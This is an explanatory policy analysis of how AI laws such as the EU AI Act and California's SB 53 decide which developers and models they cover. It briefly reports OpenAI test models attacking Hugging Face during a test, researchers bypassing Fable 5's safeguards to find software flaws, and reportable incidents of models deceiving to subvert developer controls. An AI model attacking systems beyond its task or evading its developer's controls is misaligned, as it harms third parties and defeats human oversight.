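The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts, and the European Commission can add uses within them. Changes in training methods don't affect whether a use is on the list, so software that sorts job applications is covered whether it runs on a reasoning model, a distilled model or one with open weights. Regulating by use also puts duties on the businesses that decide what an agent does, which rules that apply only to developers cannot do.

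However, the list covers only harms that legislators connected with a particular use. It leaves out an agent that pays invoices, and it left out the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, which were being used only to take a test at the time. Someone planning a cyberattack will not register that purpose. A company can also avoid the list by describing its product as performing only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, because the act exempts many such systems.

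Use-based rules can cost more than rules for developers because they apply to far more companies. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, insurance or other services. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a literal reading of the bill might have required an employer to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill's small-business exemption might have covered the employer in their example, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

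They also argue that users can do little about the most serious dangers. A bank that installs an AI model cannot tell whether the model learned during training to deceive people, and a rule for the bank makes no sense if the bank is the victim.

A rule triggered by the number of users doesn't need a list of purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned around the time of his 2024 veto, names user counts as an alternative to compute. The EU already uses them as a secondary criterion. When the Commission considers placing a model in the strictest class, the act lets it presume that the model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission may also consider the number of individual users.

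The number of users is a good measure of how many people a failure could affect. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if hundreds of millions of people rely on a system, an attacker who hides instructions in web pages could cause enormous harm through it, even if the model has no dangerous skills. But a product with fewer users can carry a greater risk of misuse. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted organisations. A trigger that counted each product's users would cover Fable 5 and miss Mythos 5, which is much more useful to an attacker.

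A rule triggered by the number of users would also take effect too late to cover harm a model does during testing, before it has any users. People who run downloaded weights don't register as users, so they wouldn't be counted.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to large AI companies as such. Their sample definition of a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties for all its risky activities, whichever model is involved.

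They begin with the problems of counting compute. Besides synthetic data, they ask how a law should treat training runs that fail and restart, or a model that keeps learning after release. They also ask whether a small model should count if a covered model designed its architecture. Each question has several reasonable answers, and states might choose different ones. Measuring a company's spending raises fewer such questions, and the list of leading companies changes far more slowly than the list of leading models.

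They add that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to raise objections. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately. For example, a company might have a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Both could pass if the law only required testing each model separately.

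American law already regulates many banks and insurers by size, and Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why these are a better comparison for AI companies than drug makers are. Drug makers don't usually do anything that makes a drug riskier after it ships, so regulators can approve it once, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. AI companies change their products constantly, and users depend on the companies' monitoring.

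Regulating the company would also remove the need to define what counts as a new model. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or selling, and report big decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a law covering only models with dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. A spending threshold avoids this problem because a company that crosses it has duties whatever its tests find.

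A trigger based on research spending would have settled one doubt about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI spends far more than $1 billion a year on research, so it would not have mattered whether its test models had passed 10^26 operations. The law's harm requirement would probably still have excused the company from reporting.

### Revenue or spending

Legislators added a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53 to avoid burdening small start-ups, then raised it to $500 million to address opposition, according to the California Assembly's analyses. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, which it defines by control, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary. A minority investor that doesn't control the laboratory is not an affiliate.

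Ball and Ramakrishnan give a similar answer to the worry that companies might split up to avoid the rules. They argue that courts and regulators already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to do this would be obvious.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending because auditors already certify it and companies have less freedom to relabel it. But a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything, and research spending is closer to the activity that creates the risk. Anthropic's proposal accepts either measure, which seems the best choice because it covers both a laboratory that relies on investors' money and a profitable company that reports little research spending.

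The $1 billion threshold would not need frequent changes. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $1 billion every nine days. Much of that pays for serving customers, but the leading companies are so far above the threshold that it could be several times higher or lower without changing which of them it covers.

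Small laboratories are hard to cover with a rule based on developer size. A final training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $3 million, so a company could complete more than 300 a year and stay below $1 billion. Staff and experiments would reduce that number, but a firm that distils a strong model needs only one run. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that this has already begun to happen. They rightly argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, but they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating everyone else, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

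The main problem with applying a size condition to foreign laboratories is enforcement. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so the condition would not exempt it, but an American regulator would have trouble inspecting its accounts or punishing a false report. A Chinese company that publishes its weights may also have no American business to lose. Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Smaller Chinese companies could be just as hard to regulate and also fall below a spending threshold, even when their models are among the best that anyone can download.

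### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

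Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. These are the company's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence. If the tests are correct, the order did very little to reduce the world's access to these abilities, and it also cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws.

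Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for testing, and quick warnings about serious weaknesses.

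The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had added safeguards and agreed to closer supervision, so it may have got what it wanted. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in *Foreign Policy in Focus*, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while rivals offer similar abilities, which may also be part of the explanation.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that these steps together amounted to licensing, regardless of what the executive order said. The Center frequently criticises the administration, but the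 Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology companies, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August and did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, described a "de facto" licensing system in which outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's August article, so the two assessments are not independent.

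### Speed against predictability

The June order took effect three days after the models' release. Officials could not have acted as quickly on a newly discovered weakness under any statute discussed here, and they did not need a compute total, a benchmark score or a list of uses to issue the order. Officials who judge case by case can therefore respond to a danger that nobody anticipated, including one from a new training method.

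A company can calculate its training compute and budget for a test, but it can't prepare for a standard that officials have not written down. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that officials could suspend American developers' flagship products with little warning. Anthropic said that blocking models over weaknesses this narrow would halt almost all new releases. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has yet shown that a leading model can resist every attempt to get past its safeguards. Officials who applied that standard consistently could therefore block any leading model.

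Unwritten standards also make favouritism hard to detect. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that a government could use this power to punish a critic, or give early access to a political ally, without anyone finding out.

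A legislature could remove much of the secrecy while keeping most of the speed. The Center wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets a fair and transparent process. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether their models will be tested.

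Officials would also need criteria for deciding how serious a weakness is. Anthropic has proposed some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same work. Companies should not be the only ones to write the standard that restricts them, but a regulator could start from this draft.

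### How the triggers compare

Developer size best meets the criteria for SB 53's yearly review, which favour definitions that are simple, clear early and verifiable by outsiders.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | No | Barely, since it rests on judgement | Choose favourable estimates |
| High-risk use | Only by the company that chooses the use | Often, from contracts and advertising | Describe the purpose differently |
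| Number of users | Roughly | Partly, because the company holds the records | Sell through resellers |
| Developer's revenue | Yes, from the previous year | Yes, from audited accounts | Stay unprofitable in sales but rich in investment |
| Developer's research spending | Yes, from the budget | With an auditor | Relabel research as something else |
| Official judgement | No | Only if officials publish their reasons | Persuade the officials |

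The four technical shifts affect these triggers differently from compute thresholds, because none of the triggers depends on how much training a model received.

| Trigger | Reasoning models | Open weights | Distillation | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Works if the estimate assumes heavy use of inference | Works only before publication | Works | Works only for foreseeable set-ups |
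| High-risk use | Works | Works for companies, not private misuse | Works | Works for listed uses |
| Number of users | Misses a few people using a lot of compute | Fails | Works for popular models | Misses agents with few users |
| Developer size | Works | Works for large publishers, before release | Misses small developers | Covers the developer's own agents |
| Official judgement | Works if officials know | Works only before publication | Works if officials know | Works only case by case |

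Rules based on developer size still work well for reasoning models because a large enough company stays covered whether it uses its compute for training or for answering. Their main weakness is distillation, which lets a small company buy or take the benefit of a large company's spending. Use-based rules can cover a small company that uses a distilled model in hiring, but they miss a large company that loses control of a model during a test.

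### Combining triggers

How a law joins two conditions matters as much as which ones it picks. SB 53 joins compute and revenue with "and" for its heavier duties, so missing either one is enough to avoid them. Joining compute and research spending with "or" would cover more developers:

| Developer | SB 53's heavier duties | Over $1 billion in research spending | Over 10^26 FLOP or over $1 billion |
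|---|---|---|---|
| Large company whose models all take less than 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $600 million and trains with 2×10^26 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| Ten-person firm that distils a strong model using 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a related compromise, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a developer's activities under the law. SB 53 already comes close to this, but it requires release reports only for models above the threshold. Extending that duty to all of a covered company's strongest models would address most of what Anthropic disclosed in December without changing the threshold. The California Department of Technology's yearly review, whose first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, does not cover such duties.

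Lawmakers can use developer size to decide who must run capability tests, which avoids requiring them of everyone or only of those who own the largest models. The results would determine which safeguards each model needs, and risk estimates would help set the passing scores. Rules based on use or permissions would apply separately to businesses that build and deploy agents.

None of this covers the ten-person firm. A spending threshold low enough to include it would also include thousands of harmless companies. Of the triggers in the tables, only official judgement could single out the firm before release, and officials would have to know that it exists. If they turned out to be wrong about the firm, a power to order tests of a particular model, with published criteria and a short time limit, would burden it much less than a ban.

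## How quickly did lawmakers respond?

Legislators will sometimes have to change whichever trigger they choose, and according to the pacing objection, they will do so too late. As a test of this prediction, the table lists the first clear public evidence of each of the four technical shifts, the first official document on how rules should treat it, and the first binding change. Delays run from the date of the public evidence, and each binding change is dated to the day it took effect.

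| Shift | First clear public evidence | First official document | Delay | First binding change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | European Commission's counting guidelines, July 2025 | 10 months | SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, January 2026 | 16 months |
| | | | | For inference compute: NONE | – |
| Near-frontier open weights | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | EU AI Act's limit on its open-source exemption, June 2024 | 7 months early | NONE | – |
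| Distillation | Small models distilled from R1, January 2025 | New York's RAISE bill, June 2025 | 5 months | NONE (New York repealed its clause before it took effect) | – |
| Agents | METR's time-horizon study, March 2025 | EU AI Act's recitals on autonomy and tools, June 2024 | 9 months early | SB 53 makes large developers assess the risk of unsupervised cyberattacks, January 2026 | 10 months |
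| | | | | For companies that build or use agents: NONE | – |

Some of these dates are debatable. Sara Hooker warned about inference, distillation and tools in July 2024, and counting from then would lengthen the delays by two to eight months. Earlier official documents may also exist for some of the shifts. But neither change would fill the empty cells.

Officials noticed the shifts quickly, and in two cases they had written about the problem before it became pressing. But the binding rules have changed only partly or not at all. Counting reinforcement learning as training compute was the easiest change, because legislators only had to add a few words to a definition in a bill they were already debating.

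Legislatures also work at very different speeds. The governor signed SB 53 less than nine months after its introduction on 7 January 2025. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### The EU's power to change its threshold

The EU act lets the Commission update parts of its rules faster than new legislation would. Article 51, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides that the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and to add benchmarks as the technology develops. A delegated act is a regulation that the Commission writes under powers from the legislature. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. A new threshold could therefore apply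 within about half a year of the Commission's decision.

By December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had used this power. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria guide the designation of models below the threshold, including distilled ones.

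Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which dates from 2023.

Legislators could have changed the 10^25 threshold in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, but the European Commission's consolidated text from later that month still has it. The Omnibus instead postponed the rules for many high-risk uses until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. A company that builds an agent to sort job applications will therefore have no high-risk duties until 33 months after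 METR's study. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought the EU time. She objects that the act demands too much, which is a different problem from rules becoming obsolete.

Leaving the threshold alone has probably done little harm. In April, the growing number of models above 10^25 created pressure for a change, and the obvious remedy was to raise the threshold. If the Commission had copied the American threshold of 10^26, most of the year's Claude models would have escaped the presumption, judging by Anthropic's December disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early on a fast-moving technology can entrench policies that don't work, and raising the threshold to 10^26 would have been an example.

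The Commission has responded faster to incidents. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding access to them, though the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Unlike California's reporting rule, the power to ask questions doesn't depend on legislators defining the right kind of incident in advance.

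EU institutions are responding more slowly to agents. On 16 November, 20 months after METR's study, the forum that advises the Commission on the act discussed agents as one possible subject for its future work. Uuk also describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their compute, which any new threshold would depend on.

### California's yearly review

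California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether each definition is clear in advance, simple and verifiable, and compare it with similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must also take views from academics, companies, the open-source community and government, and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. The department may recommend replacing compute with a measure of capability, as well as updating the compute threshold.

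The timetable makes the review less useful. The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public input at the end of May 2026, over a month before the attack on Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. Its staff can still consider both events, since the law tells them to assess recent evidence, but the disclosure came only four weeks before their deadline.

The legislature must then pass a bill, and it does not have to follow the recommendations. If a bill moved at SB 53's pace, the governor would sign it in autumn 2027 and it would take effect in January 2028, 13 months after the disclosure and 40 months after o1.

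Whether 13 months is too long depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, estimates that efficiency often doubles every 16 months and concludes that legislators will have to update the number "time and time again". At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 1.8 while the bill was pending, compared with 3.3 at the threefold yearly rate.

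Both rates are slow enough for a yearly review to keep up. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would gain more than four years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. The legislature would have to act on perhaps half of the recommendations and choose a threshold with enough margin to cover its own delay in acting.

### What legislators took out of SB 53

SB 53's drafting history helps distinguish what legislators could not have known from what they decided. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a broader bill than the one Governor Newsom signed in September. The earlier version defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and it applied the main duties to that developer's other general-purpose models too.

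| Provision | July 2025 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need a release report | All of a large developer's new foundation models | Only those above 10^26 operations |
| Loss of control that a developer must report | Causes death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Causes death or injury |
| Deception that a developer must report | Subverts the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | Also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
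| Stolen or altered weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable if death or injury results |
| Revenue condition | $100 million, added by the committee | $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Who updates the definition of covered developers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |

The July version would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Its reporting duty applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, so if OpenAI had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, the unpublished training totals of the two OpenAI models would not have mattered. The money Hugging Face spent stopping and investigating the attack would probably have counted as damage to rights in money or property, though OpenAI could have disputed that.

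The July version would also have required release reports for the Claude models trained below the threshold, if Anthropic had trained any model above it.

By September, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee noted that the bill now excluded models below the compute threshold and required that certain incidents result in actual harm. It also noted that the bill no longer required independent audits from 2030, that companies would not have to publish their assessments of internal use, and that the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

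The other two changes had less effect on what happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn far more than $500 million a year, so a $100 million condition would have covered the same two companies. The attorney general's first regulation was not due until January 2027, so that power might not have helped with the July attack. It would have mattered afterwards, because the attorney general could have lowered the compute threshold for well-resourced companies without waiting for a new statute. *California’s SB 53*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the final law instead leaves any update to the legislature.

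### What legislators had foreseen

Both committee analyses warned that more efficient training could reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, and that compute might not remain the best proxy for risk. The state's expert report, by Bommasani and colleagues, had advised in June 2025 that legislators should be able to change "the metrics altogether" as well as the numbers. Three industry groups, citing DeepSeek, had written to the committee that small companies could build models as capable as those of large ones. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold and that efficiency gains could put riskier models below it too.

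The law's findings show that the legislature knowingly accepted the risk from smaller developers. According to ARI, Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

But legislators seem to have misjudged where the gap would appear first. According to the findings, the future danger would come from models made by smaller companies or models behind the frontier. The models Anthropic disclosed came from one of the leading companies, and some had advanced the frontier.

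The committee's own examples suggest this had already started. In September 2025 it named four modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. By outside estimates, at least three of them (all but Gemini 2.0) probably took too little compute to meet the bill's own definition. The committee still described frontier models as generally those that take the most compute to train, because it believed progress came mostly from scaling up. Better information might have changed the threshold, but DeepSeek's low compute was already public, and the industry groups had pointed this out.

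Legislators had foreseen the general problem of falling compute, and they deliberately left out small developers and harmless incidents. They probably did not realise how many leading models their threshold already missed.

### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom responded to the Hugging Face break-in with an executive order on 18 September 2026, two months after the attack became public. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI laws, with advice from national experts. The agency had to consider whether the state should:

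- place independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out audits;
- have such organisations check the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular tests that it works;
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents that companies had recently reported.

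CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Besides requiring audits and a way to shut models down, SB 1047 would have created a board that could update which models the law covered. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that any framework must "keep pace with the technology itself". None of the four items in the 2026 order concerns the board's power or the compute threshold, which the order leaves to the Department of Technology's review.

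The agency published its recommendations on 18 November, four months after the break-in became public. An executive order cannot rewrite a statute, so companies have the same reporting duties as before. The order also speeds up two laws that Newsom had signed earlier in September. SB 813 requires the state to publish criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, which the agency must prepare by December 2027.

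### Could the rules have kept up?

Legislators rejected workable clauses, which undercuts the objection that AI changed too fast for anyone to draft effective rules. The July version of SB 53 came a year before the Hugging Face attack and 17 months before Anthropic's disclosure. It would probably have covered most of both, because it applied to a leading company's whole range of models and counted damage to property as harm. Neither provision required drafters to predict how engineers would train models in 2026.

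Sceptics can answer that the availability of such clauses means little because legislators regularly refuse them. Newsom vetoed the bill that included the updating board, California's legislature removed the attorney general's power, and New York's removed its distillation clause. Companies have a strong interest in narrow, fixed definitions and lobby for them. Europe kept an adjustable clause, but the Commission has not used it in the two years since the act became law. Legislators can use an accurate prediction that rules will lag, whatever causes the lag.

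That answer is a persuasive forecast of how legislatures behave, but it supports a different remedy. Drafting better rules has little point if engineers move too fast for any rule. But if lobbying removes the clauses that would have kept a rule current, supporters of those clauses can try again after an incident has changed the politics, as California's governor has started to do. Three cases in two states are also a small sample, and the legislators were writing the first laws of their kind under threat of a veto.

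The response is weaker for distillation and open weights. Even the July version of the bill barred the attorney general from adding small developers by regulation, so a small firm with a strong distilled model would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted. For open weights, the bill called for developers to explain how they would monitor and respond to incidents only "to the extent" that they controlled the model. Neither version covered dangerous models whose weights were already public.
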